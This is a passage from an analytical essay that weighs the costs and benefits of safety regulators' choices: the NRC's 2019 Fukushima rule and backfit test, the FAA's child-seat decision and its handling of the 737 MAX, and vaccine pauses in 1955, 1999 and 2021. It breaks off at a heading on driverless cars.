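In December 2016 the staff sent the commission a draft final rule that would have made the 2012 orders on backup cooling and fuel pools permanent. It would also have required plants to protect their emergency equipment against the newly calculated flood and earthquake hazards, and to train and hold drills for such events. On 24 January 2019 the commission voted 3 to 2 to approve the first part and remove most of the rest.

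The majority relied on the backfit rule. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the majority found no basis for concluding that the deleted provisions would substantially increase protection. It also noted that the NRC could still order changes plant by plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, added that owners had already spent more than $4 billion on extra equipment. That is about $40 million per reactor, compared with $700 million to $1 billion for the upgrades in Japan.

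The dissenters, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, thought the majority had discarded the main lesson of the accident. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons*, Burns noted that Fukushima happened because the operator and regulator had failed to act on new knowledge about floods. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) makes the dissenters' case in detail. Operators of about two-thirds of American plants had found flood hazards greater than those the plants were designed for. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the new estimate of the water level from extreme local rain was more than 25 feet above the original design level.

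A flood above the design level does not necessarily melt the fuel, since a plant may have spare margin or temporary barriers, and FLEX provides another way to cool the reactor. Still, the deleted provisions look cheap. Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* puts the cost per site at $1.7 million for the proposed rule and $110,000 for the final one. If an accident costs $330 billion, the difference of about $1.6 million would pay for itself if it cut a site's total chance of such an accident by 1 in 200,000. Any new walls would cost more, but only the plants with the worst hazards would need them.

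Under the backfit rule, the NRC cannot make that comparison first. A change that brings only a small gain in safety fails the third step however little it costs, so officials never reach the fourth. The accounting used throughout these cases would accept a measure with a small benefit if that benefit exceeded the cost. The backfit rule therefore guards well against overcorrection but can produce undercorrection, as it probably did with the 2019 rule, at least for the plants with the greatest flood hazards. Japan, with its long reviews and idle reactors, is now overcorrecting.

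### Inspection by other plants

The NRC's rules set a minimum, and the industry has also run its own inspections since 1979, when utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends teams of its own staff and experienced people from other plants to examine each plant about every two years. They watch operators work, compare the plant with the best in the industry and give it a grade. INPO shares the grades with the heads of the other companies but does not publish them.

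Owners take the grades seriously partly because chief executives see how they compare with their peers and know that a bad accident at one plant would hurt them all. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO does not have to pass a backfit test, so it can press for improvements that the NRC could not order. It also helped to coordinate FLEX.

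Secrecy encourages frankness, but it prevents the public from checking the results. Peer inspections can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Peer inspections had not caught the damage, and the NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection that found it.

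### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The NRC has most recently been under pressure to loosen its requirements. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, told the agency to rewrite its regulations. It called for decisions within 18 months on new reactors and within 12 on keeping old ones running, lighter routine oversight, and stricter conditions for requiring design changes once construction has begun. It criticised the NRC for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the costs of doing so, which is the argument about countervailing risks applied to a regulator. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, which made the agency less independent of the White House.

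The order set deadlines of February 2026 for proposed rules and November 2026 for final ones. In July 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained the backfit rule's test of a substantial increase in protection. The NRC must meet that test to add a requirement but not to remove one.

A less visible part of the order could matter more for future backfits. It directed the NRC to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds some cancer risk. Most of the health benefit in the filter calculation came from avoiding low doses spread over many people and many years. If the NRC gave such doses less weight, measures that limit a release would be even less likely to pass the cost test. The change would be sound if the evidence showed that low doses are harmless, but scientists still disagree about that.

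### What the absence of a later accident shows

The absence of a US meltdown since 2011 is weak evidence about whether the filters would be worth their cost. The 31 reactors have run for fewer than 500 reactor-years since then. At the staff's estimated rate of one accident per 50,000 reactor-years, the chance of no accident in 500 reactor-years is 99%. At one per 2,000, the rate at which a filter alone would break even, the chance is still 78%. An accident would have been much stronger evidence, because it is about 22 times as likely at the higher rate.

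The operating record since Fukushima provides more evidence about the decision not to stop the reactors. Closing the two reactors at San Onofre cost about $335 million each in the first year, counting the extra carbon dioxide. If an accident costs $110 billion, idling a reactor for a year at that cost is worthwhile only if its chance of an accident that year is above about 1 in 330. American reactors have run for roughly 1,500 reactor-years since Fukushima without such an accident. At a rate of 1 in 330, they should have had four or five, and the chance of having none is about 1%. If an accident costs $250 billion, a third of the highest estimate for Fukushima, the break-even rate falls to about 1 in 750 and the chance of having none rises to 13%. That is weaker evidence, but it still supports the decision to keep the reactors running.

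## Air safety: the child-seat decision and the Boeing 737 MAX

When the NRC considered filters, it compared their price with the accident harm they would prevent. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, considered child seats, it also faced the problem that people might respond by doing something more dangerous, which was not a concern with filters.

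In the United States a child under two may fly free on an adult's lap. No parent can reliably hold on to a child in a crash, and the FAA agrees that infants are safer in a child seat. But the child seat needs an aircraft seat of its own, so a mandate would make most parents buy another ticket. On 25 August 2005 the FAA announced that it would not impose one, because some families would drive instead. Nearly 43,000 people had died on American roads the year before and 13 on commercial flights, according to the Associated Press' *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets* (2005). The FAA expected a mandate to cause 13 to 42 extra deaths over ten years, a figure quoted in Reason's *Why Does the NTSB Hate Babies?*

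### How many families would have to drive

Newman, a paediatrician and epidemiologist, and two colleagues had already worked out how many families would have to switch before a mandate did more harm than good. The calculation in Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, runs as follows:

1. Infants board about 6.5 million flights a year. From 1982 to 2001 American airlines had 27.7 deaths per 100 million boardings, and 30% of those deaths came in crashes that somebody survived, the only kind in which a seat could help.
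2. In such a crash, an infant on a lap has 1.25 times the average passenger's risk of death, and an infant in a child seat has half the average risk. Child seats would therefore prevent 6.5 million × 27.7 / 100 million × 0.3 × (1.25 − 0.5) ≈ 0.4 deaths a year.
3. A family that drives covers an extra 300 miles for each flight it gives up. The national rate was 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles. Newman and colleagues raised it by half because these cars carry more people, then cut it to three-tenths because the drivers are mostly sober, about 30 years old and often on rural interstates. That gives about 2 deaths per million flights replaced.
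4. Flying would have killed about 0.85 members of the same families, so each million flights replaced adds about 1.2 deaths.

If every family switched, the mandate would add about 7.8 deaths a year, so it breaks even when

*0.4 / 7.8 ≈ 5%*

of families drive. Newman and colleagues' own figure, before this rounding, is 5.4%. It falls to about 1% if these parents drive no more safely than the average motorist, and rises to 13% if the average trip is 200 miles. They thought it unlikely to exceed 15%, and they did not try to estimate how many families would really switch.

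The FAA tried to measure the hidden costs of a child-seat requirement in 1995 and again in its *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011). The table's break-even shares for the two FAA estimates are calculated from its other columns.

| Estimate | Infant deaths prevented in 10 years | Families expected to drive | Road deaths caused in 10 years | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, 1995 | at most 5 | about 20% | 87 | about 1% |
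| Newman and colleagues, 2003 | about 4 | no estimate | no estimate | 5.4% |
| FAA, 2011 | about 1 | 14% | 72 | about 0.2% |

The share of families expected to switch to driving is the weakest estimate here. For trips under 500 miles, the FAA assumed that a third of flying families would switch, and it thought this might be too low because 95% of travellers on such trips already go by road. But families who still fly short distances prefer flying or are in a hurry, so the average traveller's choices don't predict theirs well. Some parents already buy a seat for their infant, and a mandate would not raise their costs. An FAA official told the Flight Safety Foundation (2011) that the agency had no data on how many do.

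The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, has objected to the FAA's estimates since the 1990s. Its *Disposition of Safety Recommendation A-95-51* (2004) repeats the view that the estimates rest on incomplete information. This was a good objection in 2003, when the case for requiring child seats depended on whether 3% or 20% of families would drive instead of fly. It has mattered less as flying has become safer. Airline deaths fell from 25 per 100 million people carried in 1987–1994 to 0.3 in the four years before the 2011 update, and no infant had died in 17 years whom a seat would have saved. The remaining benefit is so small that one family in 500 switching to driving would cancel it.

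The child-seat mandate would also cost far more than its safety benefit is worth. Even if no family switched to driving, a $200 ticket for every infant would cost about $1.3 billion per death prevented. At a value of a statistical life of $9 million, the protection is worth about $1.40 per round trip.

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. Three infants were on adults' laps, and one mother believed for a time that her son had gone through the hole. CNN (2025) reports that the NTSB asked again for a child-seat rule and that the FAA repeated its concern that families would drive instead. Anthony Brickhouse, a crash investigator, suspected that the FAA was protecting airline profits. But a blowout that killed three infants every ten years would raise the break-even share to only about 0.6%, so the concern about driving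 could explain the FAA's position without that motive. Lowering the price of the seat would be better. The FAA's 1995 analysis found that letting parents use an empty neighbouring seat for free was far superior to a mandate.

The agency has been less thorough about soft baby carriers. It bars parents from wearing a baby in one during take-off and landing, so they must hold the child in their arms. In *Allow Carriers on Planes*, Kaufman (2026) praises the child-seat decision and asks the FAA to compare carriers with holding a child in the same way. A carrier could be worse in a crash, since an adult thrown forward may crush a child strapped to the chest, but the tests behind the ban did not include soft carriers.

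### Road deaths after September 11

The FAA's reasoning holds only if people who give up flying drive instead, and more of them die. The best-known evidence comes from the year after hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001. Passenger-miles on US airlines in October 2001 were 20% lower than a year earlier.

In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) compared fatal road crashes in each of the twelve months after the September 11 attacks with the average for the same month in 1996–2000. After adjusting for the slightly higher rate already seen in early 2001, he found 1,505 extra fatal crashes, or about 1,595 deaths, six times the number of people who died aboard the four hijacked planes. Driving rose most on rural interstates, which carry much long-distance traffic, and both driving and crashes returned to normal after a year.

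*Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) estimates up to 2,300 extra road deaths in total. Its baseline comes from a statistical model that adjusts for long-term trends, weather and road conditions, while Gigerenzer's is a simple average. Gigerenzer's figures imply about 110 extra deaths a month from October to December 2001 and peak in January and March 2002, whereas Blalock and colleagues found 327 a month in late 2001, fading afterwards. That winter was unusually warm, which encourages driving, and Gigerenzer's average does not remove that effect.

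The other estimate also varies between versions of the paper by Blalock and colleagues. Another version gives about 2,170 deaths, and a 2005 draft, covered by The Cornell Daily Sun (2005), gave 1,200. In that early work they compared deaths involving private vehicles with deaths involving commercial ones, reasoning that bad weather affects both. But the United States was in recession for most of 2001, and a recession takes lorries off the road, which would make private driving look deadlier by comparison.

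The mileage data allow a rough check. Over the twelve months, Americans drove about 2%, or 56 billion miles, more than the earlier trend implied. At 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, that accounts for about 840 deaths. A higher toll would require the extra driving to have been more dangerous than usual, perhaps because people were anxious or making unfamiliar long trips. There is good evidence that deaths increased, but the larger totals are not well supported.

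The form of transport people switch to also depends on the place. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains but did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise. After the London bombings of July 2005, more Londoners cycled. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, found 214 extra cyclist casualties in six months, a rise of 15%, and no detectable increase in car accidents.

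Fear drove most of these changes, whereas a child-seat mandate would raise the price of flying, so they don't show what share of families would switch to driving. Airport security is a closer parallel because the government requires it and it adds cost and delay. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an estimate that the security procedures introduced after the attacks led to 500 or more extra road deaths a year.

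### The 737 MAX after the first crash

The FAA erred in the other direction with the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could act repeatedly, and the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

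On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for stopping an unwanted nose-down movement. Its engineers also estimated that, if nobody fixed the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes, with some 2,900 deaths, over the fleet's life of 30 to 45 years. They combined the chance of a sensor fault with a 1 in 100 chance that a crew would fail to respond correctly, and applied the result to an expected fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. The FAA let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on new software. The public learned of the estimate at a congressional hearing in December 2019.

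Fifteen crashes over the fleet's lifetime would be one per 10,000 to 14,000 aircraft-years. About 350 MAX aircraft were flying by early 2019. At that rate, if the fix took eight months, the chance of a second crash before it arrived was about 2%.

The estimate itself was wrong, and the FAA had reason to suspect it. Judging by Boeing's deliveries, the fleet had flown for only about 150 aircraft-years when the Lion Air aircraft crashed. At a rate of one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years, the chance of a crash that early was about 1.5%. Two crews had encountered the fault, because the same aircraft had malfunctioned on its previous flight. One of the two had crashed, which would be unlikely if only 1 in 100 crews failed to handle the fault.

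On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

The FAA could have done more without grounding the fleet, for example by requiring simulator training on the fault. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. At that price, training crews for 350 aircraft would have cost $350 million. The lives lost in the second crash, valued at $9 million each, come to $1.4 billion, and the grounding that followed cost Boeing about $18.6 billion. Training would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of a second crash by about two percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would have saved the Ethiopian flight, but the FAA's response was an undercorrection on any plausible reading of the evidence it had.

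### The grounding

China grounded the MAX on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. The FAA followed on 13 March and lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. European regulators took until January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights in January 2023. The FAA had refused to commit itself to a date, and it published its proposed conditions for comment in August 2020. The final ones required airlines to:

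- install software that compares two sensors, acts once per event and never pushes harder than a pilot can pull back;
- install a working alert for when the sensors disagree;
- reroute some of the wiring that controls the tail;
- adopt rewritten emergency procedures and train every MAX pilot in a simulator;
- test the sensors and make a flight without passengers in each aircraft before returning it to service.

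Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines. The fleet had two crashes in roughly 280 aircraft-years. At that rate, about 390 aircraft flying unchanged for another 20 months, the length of the grounding, would have had four or five more crashes and about 800 deaths, a loss valued at some $7 billion. That is well below Boeing's estimate, but airlines could not have filled an aircraft that crashed every few months, so Boeing would have borne much of the cost anyway. Engineers also found further problems during the grounding, including a computer fault that could push the nose down, so returning the MAX to service with only MCAS repaired would have carried its own risk. The decision to ground the MAX is easy to defend, but whether 20 months was too long is open to dispute.

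### Separate investigators, protected reports and narrow orders

Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1974, partly because it might have to criticise the department that contains the FAA. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. The FAA must respond to the recommendations but does not have to adopt them, and the NTSB publishes its rating of the response. It rated the FAA's response on child seats "unacceptable" in 1995, "acceptable" in 1999, when a rule seemed to be on the way, and "unacceptable" again in 2004.

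This independence lets the investigator publicly blame the regulator. Foreign authorities led the inquiries into the two MAX crashes, but in September 2019 the NTSB used its own findings to challenge the FAA's assumptions about how quickly pilots respond to a fault. After the door-plug accident, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said "this accident never should have happened" and faulted Boeing and the FAA for not doing enough (Funk, 2025, *NTSB Chair says systemic failures led to door plug flying off Boeing*). The NTSB (2025) made 11 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing.

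The NTSB's single mission has a drawback, because its aviation cases don't include families who die on the road. On child seats, the FAA did the risk-risk analysis, while the NTSB pressed for a mandate that could lead some families to drive instead. The NTSB's June 2025 press release, *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, asks for greater "voluntary use" of child seats, which would avoid most of the problem. The division of labour works if one body is free to raise the alarm and another has to consider the remedy's effects.

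Aviation also collects warnings before anyone dies, through a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics use it to report mistakes and hazards. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally does not penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. In November 2018 a MAX captain used the system to call the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The report did not stop the MAX from flying, and the system did not reach the engineers who knew most. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

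The FAA's usual tool is the airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. Unlike the NRC under its backfit rule, the FAA does not first have to show a substantial increase in overall protection. The order covers only the affected design. The 2019 grounding left thousands of older 737s in service, and after the door-plug accident the FAA grounded only the 171 MAX 9s with the same panel. It approved an inspection procedure 18 days later, and airlines returned each aircraft to service once it passed inspection.

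### Why aviation may be a special case

Aviation's lessons may not carry over to other technologies, because airlines fly so often, with nearly 40 million flights in 2019, that a serious design fault shows up quickly. The FAA underestimated the MAX's crash rate by a factor of about 70, and two crashes less than five months apart revealed the error. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors had a 1 in 5,000 chance of an accident per year, ten times many engineers' estimates, an accident would happen only about once every 11 years. Regulators could not rely on learning from accidents with a technology whose first accident could be irreversible.

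Fast feedback has a drawback, though, when it comes from fatal accidents. The second MAX crash killed 157 people, and most of the evidence against the FAA's estimate was already available after the first. The child-seat decision did not depend on feedback. The FAA estimated in advance how many families would drive instead of fly, and Newman and colleagues calculated that even a small share would cancel the benefit.

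The objection about substitutes is stronger. When regulators ground one type of aircraft, passengers can board another that is about as safe, but when a measure makes flying more expensive, some drive instead. A narrow order therefore leaves people with a similar substitute, but only if other suppliers have spare capacity. Airlines could fill empty seats and keep older aircraft flying. American reactors already run at about 90% of their maximum output, so even if an order closed only one reactor design, coal or gas would replace most of the lost power.

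## Vaccine safety pauses and withdrawals

Stopping a vaccine does more harm when people cannot get another one, because they stay exposed to the disease. Grounding an aircraft likewise does more harm when other flights have few spare seats. In the United States, health authorities briefly halted polio vaccination in 1955 and paused a COVID-19 vaccine for ten days in 2021. A rotavirus vaccine left the US market permanently in 1999.

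### Live virus in the polio vaccine

On 12 April 1955 the US government licensed six companies to sell Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which contains virus made harmless with formaldehyde. Two weeks later officials learned that six children had developed polio after being injected with vaccine from one of the companies, Cutter Laboratories. On 27 April the Surgeon General, head of the Public Health Service, asked Cutter to recall all its vaccine. The next day he set up a national unit to track polio cases.

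The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) gives the evidence against Cutter's vaccine. Within a month of injection, 69 of the roughly 409,000 people who received it developed polio, or 17 per 100,000. Among nearly 5 million people who received other companies' vaccine, the rate was below 1 per 100,000. In 43 of 55 Cutter cases, paralysis began in the injected limb, as it usually does in monkeys injected with live virus.

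Cutter's vaccine had already been recalled, but on 7 May the Surgeon General suspended the whole national programme because investigators had found a weakness in the process that every company used. Tests often still detected live virus after the formaldehyde should have inactivated it. Companies had to submit records only for the batches they wanted to sell, so the government had not seen these failures. Government experts inspected the plants one by one, and batches that passed stricter tests became available from 13 May. Later that month a new scientific committee began advising on which batches to release.

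*The Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955) linked 204 polio cases and 11 deaths to Cutter's vaccine. More than half of the patients were relatives of vaccinated children. About three-quarters of the cases were paralytic, or roughly 37 per 100,000 people vaccinated. In New York State that year, the rate of paralytic polio was 4.0 per 100,000 vaccinated children and 20.9 per 100,000 unvaccinated children, so sound vaccine prevented about 17 paralytic cases per 100,000. Cutter's vaccine therefore paralysed about twice as many people as a sound vaccine would have protected from paralysis, and the recall was clearly right.

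The national suspension is harder to judge. Time's *Cutter Verdict* reported that 6.5 million children had received the vaccine by late summer, instead of the planned 20 million. At New York's rates, leaving the other 13.5 million unvaccinated would have led to about 2,300 more paralytic cases. Some of those children would have gone unvaccinated anyway because vaccine was scarce, and the stricter tests made the later batches safer. Little polio was circulating in early May, so stopping for a week or two did little harm. Most of the harm came from the slow recovery afterwards.

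Massachusetts went further and kept the vaccine blocked through the worst polio epidemic in its history, with 3,844 cases, according to Time. Vaccination would have prevented only some of these cases, because that year it went mostly to seven- and eight-year-olds. Canada never paused its programme, which used vaccine from a single laboratory in Toronto. The health minister, Paul Martin, let it continue after a weekend of tense meetings with the programme's officials, as Frank Gray recalled in The Independent.

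### The rotavirus vaccine that never came back

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Before vaccines, it killed between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year worldwide, most of them in poor countries, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first vaccine, RotaShield, on 31 August 1998, and American infants began to receive it routinely.

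A few infants in the trials of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The trials were too small to show whether the vaccine was responsible. Officials listed the condition as a possible side effect and added a search term for it to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which collects reports of illness after vaccination. By July 1999 the system had received 15 reports of intussusception, and the authorities suspended the vaccine. A national study then confirmed a higher risk in the two weeks after a dose, as *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* recounts. The manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew RotaShield on 15 October in consultation with the FDA.

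*Rotavirus Vaccines*, a review, puts the risk of intussusception, a bowel blockage, from the withdrawn vaccine at between one in 4,670 and one in 9,474 vaccinated infants. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* gives a central estimate of one in 10,000. At that rate, vaccinating all of the roughly 4 million infants born in the United States each year would cause about 400 cases. Few American children died of rotavirus, because hospitals could treat the dehydration, so withdrawing the vaccine there was defensible.

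The balance of benefits and risks was very different in poor countries. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* estimates that the vaccines now in use prevent 74,000 deaths and cause 201 across 135 low- and middle-income countries, with one extra blocked bowel per 46,000 children vaccinated. If the risk were one in 10,000, as with RotaShield, the vaccines would cause about 920 deaths but still save 80 lives for each one lost, or 40 if the risk were one in 5,000.

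After the withdrawal, these countries could no longer choose RotaShield either. *Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that replacements were licensed after eight more years of research, but the FDA licensed one, RotaTeq, in February 2006, a little over six years after the withdrawal. The number of children who died because of the delay depends on how many would have received RotaShield. If it had reached a tenth of the children at risk and prevented half of the deaths among them, it would have saved 18,000 to 30,000 lives a year. That coverage is a guess, and poor countries might have taken years to buy the vaccine. But even a much lower figure would far exceed the harm that the withdrawal prevented in the United States.

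The replacement rotavirus vaccines also cause intussusception, in about 1 to 6 of every 100,000 infants, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*. Regulators kept them in use, and many countries gave the first dose only to young infants, whose natural risk is low.

### Ten days in April 2021

Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine needed one dose, while the two other vaccines then in use in the United States, both based on messenger RNA (mRNA), needed two. By 12 April 2021 about 6.8 million Americans had received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and six of them, all women aged 18 to 48, had developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with a low platelet count. The next day the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use. Speed mattered partly because doctors needed to know that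 heparin, a common treatment for clots, can make this kind worse.

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts that advises the CDC, met in public on 14 April. It decided it needed more data, including clotting rates by age and sex, before changing its advice. By its next meeting, on 23 April, investigators had confirmed 15 cases in 7.98 million doses, and three of the patients had died. The committee voted 10–4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a new FDA warning about the risk to women under 50. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that the four who voted against wanted stronger wording.

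The pause was short partly because monitoring and review systems already existed. In 1955 the government had to create a surveillance unit after the first cases, whereas in 2021 a safety subgroup of the committee had been reviewing reports every week since vaccination began. The committee could meet a day after the pause started, and the date of its second meeting gave analysts a deadline.

The CDC's *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) Summary Report* (2021) sets out four options, from ending use of the vaccine to resuming without restrictions beyond the FDA's warning. Limiting it to people over 50 would have prevented most of the clots and been easy to explain. But clinics might have had to stock two vaccines, and young men, whose risk was low, would have lost access to it. Health departments were also relying on the single-dose vaccine for people they might not reach twice,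 such as those who were homeless or housebound.

### Benefit and risk by age

MacNeil and colleagues compared a million people who received the vaccine with a million who went without any vaccine for a month. The next table adds an estimate of clotting deaths, assuming that one case in five is fatal, as three of the first 15 were. Its last column gives the break-even share. If more than that share of recipients would otherwise have gone unvaccinated for the month, the vaccine would have prevented more deaths than it caused.

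| Per million doses | COVID-19 deaths prevented | Clotting cases | Clotting deaths | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–49 | 6 | 7 | 1.4 | 23% |
| Women 50 and over | 394 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05% |
| Men 18–49 | 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Men 50 and over | 471 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The vaccine was better than no vaccine for every group, but for a younger woman who could get an mRNA vaccine the same week, it added a risk and almost no benefit. Four of the 15 patients were still in intensive care when the committee voted. If all four had died, the break-even share for younger women would have risen to 54%. But protection lasts longer than a month, which lowers all the break-even shares.

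The committee's decision therefore made sense mainly while other vaccines were hard to get. In December 2021, after Oliver (2021) presented newer evidence in *Updates to the benefit/risk assessment for Janssen COVID-19 vaccines*, the committee recommended the mRNA vaccines over Janssen's. By then most Americans could easily get an mRNA vaccine.

The CDC also modelled the effect on the whole population over six months. Resuming for all adults would prevent 586 to 1,435 COVID-19 deaths and cause 26 clotting cases, while resuming only for people over 50 would prevent 54 to 257 deaths and cause two cases. On these figures, the age limit would have avoided 24 clotting cases but led to at least 500 more COVID-19 deaths, largely because vaccinating younger adults also protects the people around them. But the CDC assumed that clinics could not give mRNA vaccines any faster to compensate. If they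 could, the limit would have led to far fewer additional deaths.

### What the pause cost

The same figures give a rough cost for the pause itself. Clinics had given 6.8 million doses in about six weeks, so ten days without the vaccine postponed about 1.6 million. About half of recipients were over 50, which means that a million doses prevented roughly 220 deaths a month. Ten days is a third of a month, so the delay cost up to

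*1.6 × 220 / 3 ≈ 120 deaths*

if nobody took another vaccine instead. If four in five did, the cost falls to about 25. In return, the pause avoided about three clotting cases and helped doctors treat later ones correctly.

Nearly all of the deaths caused by the pause were among people over 50. Pausing only for younger adults would have caused one or two deaths. Going without the vaccine for a month would have been safer for people over 50 only if the vaccine caused more than 2,000 clotting cases per million doses, and nobody had yet reported a case in that age group. Even with heavy underreporting, the risk could not have come close to that level. A pause for younger women was reasonable, since symptoms took one to two weeks to appear and the number of cases more than doubled in nine days. Extending it to older people looks like an overcorrection unless it had some other benefit.

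### Do visible pauses protect trust?

Defenders of the pause argue that it did other good by showing the public that officials investigate problems quickly and openly. The committee's safety subgroup thought that prompt, open communication was crucial to maintaining confidence. People who suspected officials of hiding side effects might refuse every vaccine.

The pause clearly damaged the vaccine's reputation. The share of Americans willing to take it fell from 49% to 19% within a week. Evidence on attitudes to vaccines in general was mixed. In one poll, 40% of respondents were more willing to be vaccinated than a month earlier, but in another, about half of unvaccinated people were less willing, whatever the brand.

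Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, surveyed about 56,000 unvaccinated Americans online. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 during it, then levelled off. They conclude that public attitudes may be more resilient than officials fear. But the result does not show that the pause helped, because willing people were leaving the sample as they got vaccinated, which raises the hesitant share even if nobody changes their mind, and they left faster in early April than in May. Only 5% to 7% of those who saw the surveys agreed to take part.

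Europe offers a better comparison because only some countries paused. Between 10 and 16 March 2021, 19 of 28 countries stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine over a similar clotting problem. The European Medicines Agency backed the vaccine on 18 March, and the 19 countries resumed the following week. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared vaccination in the two groups before and after the pauses. In countries that paused, the share of adults with a first dose was 0.52 percentage points lower and the share with both doses was 1.49 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

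The non-significant result does not rule out a sizeable effect. The reported p-value of 0.86 implies a margin of about six points either way on the first-dose estimate, so the study could not have detected a loss of several million first doses. People in the nine other countries also heard about the clots, which would shrink any difference. Jain and Lorgelly excluded Denmark and Norway because those countries never resumed using the vaccine, so the result applies only to short pauses.

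Surveys taken at the time gave similar results. In *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022) found that willingness to be vaccinated in Luxembourg and nearby areas fell sharply in the days before the European Medicines Agency's statement, then largely recovered. In *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions*, De Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022) surveyed people in the Netherlands shortly before and after the suspension there and found no significant change in their intentions. *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, which surveyed 35,000 people in 28 countries, finds that the AstraZeneca controversy added only a little to hesitancy that was already growing, although trust in institutions was slowly declining. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites a study by Deiana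 and colleagues in which Italy's suspension moved people towards the Pfizer vaccine.

These studies are evidence against the fear that a brief pause will wreck a vaccination campaign. They do not support the claim that pausing builds trust, since countries that did not pause did no worse. None of them tested the case that defenders of pauses worry about most, in which officials say nothing and the public finds out later.

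The 1955 record is also ambiguous. A CDC history, *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, credits the quick investigation with restoring confidence in the polio vaccine. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that vaccination rates fell worldwide after the Cutter cases, and that a report linking 37 more cases to Wyeth's polio vaccine stayed confidential.

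Surveys may never settle the question, because even a very small change in trust would matter. If the American pause persuaded 100,000 extra people to be vaccinated, and vaccination prevented 220 deaths a month per million of them for six months, the pause would have saved about 130 lives. That is slightly more than the highest estimate of the deaths it caused. Those 100,000 people would be fewer than one in a thousand of the adults who were still unvaccinated. If the pause instead deterred 100,000 people from being vaccinated, the highest estimate of deaths would roughly double.

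## Driverless cars after the 2023 Cruise accident

When a country stops driverless cars, people remain exposed to the risks of human drivers. Among AI systems, driverless cars are the closest parallel to nuclear power because their substitute, human driving, has a well-measured death rate. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and in 2022 about 1.34 people died for every 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). These figures imply about 42,900 deaths a year.

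### The accident and the missing footage

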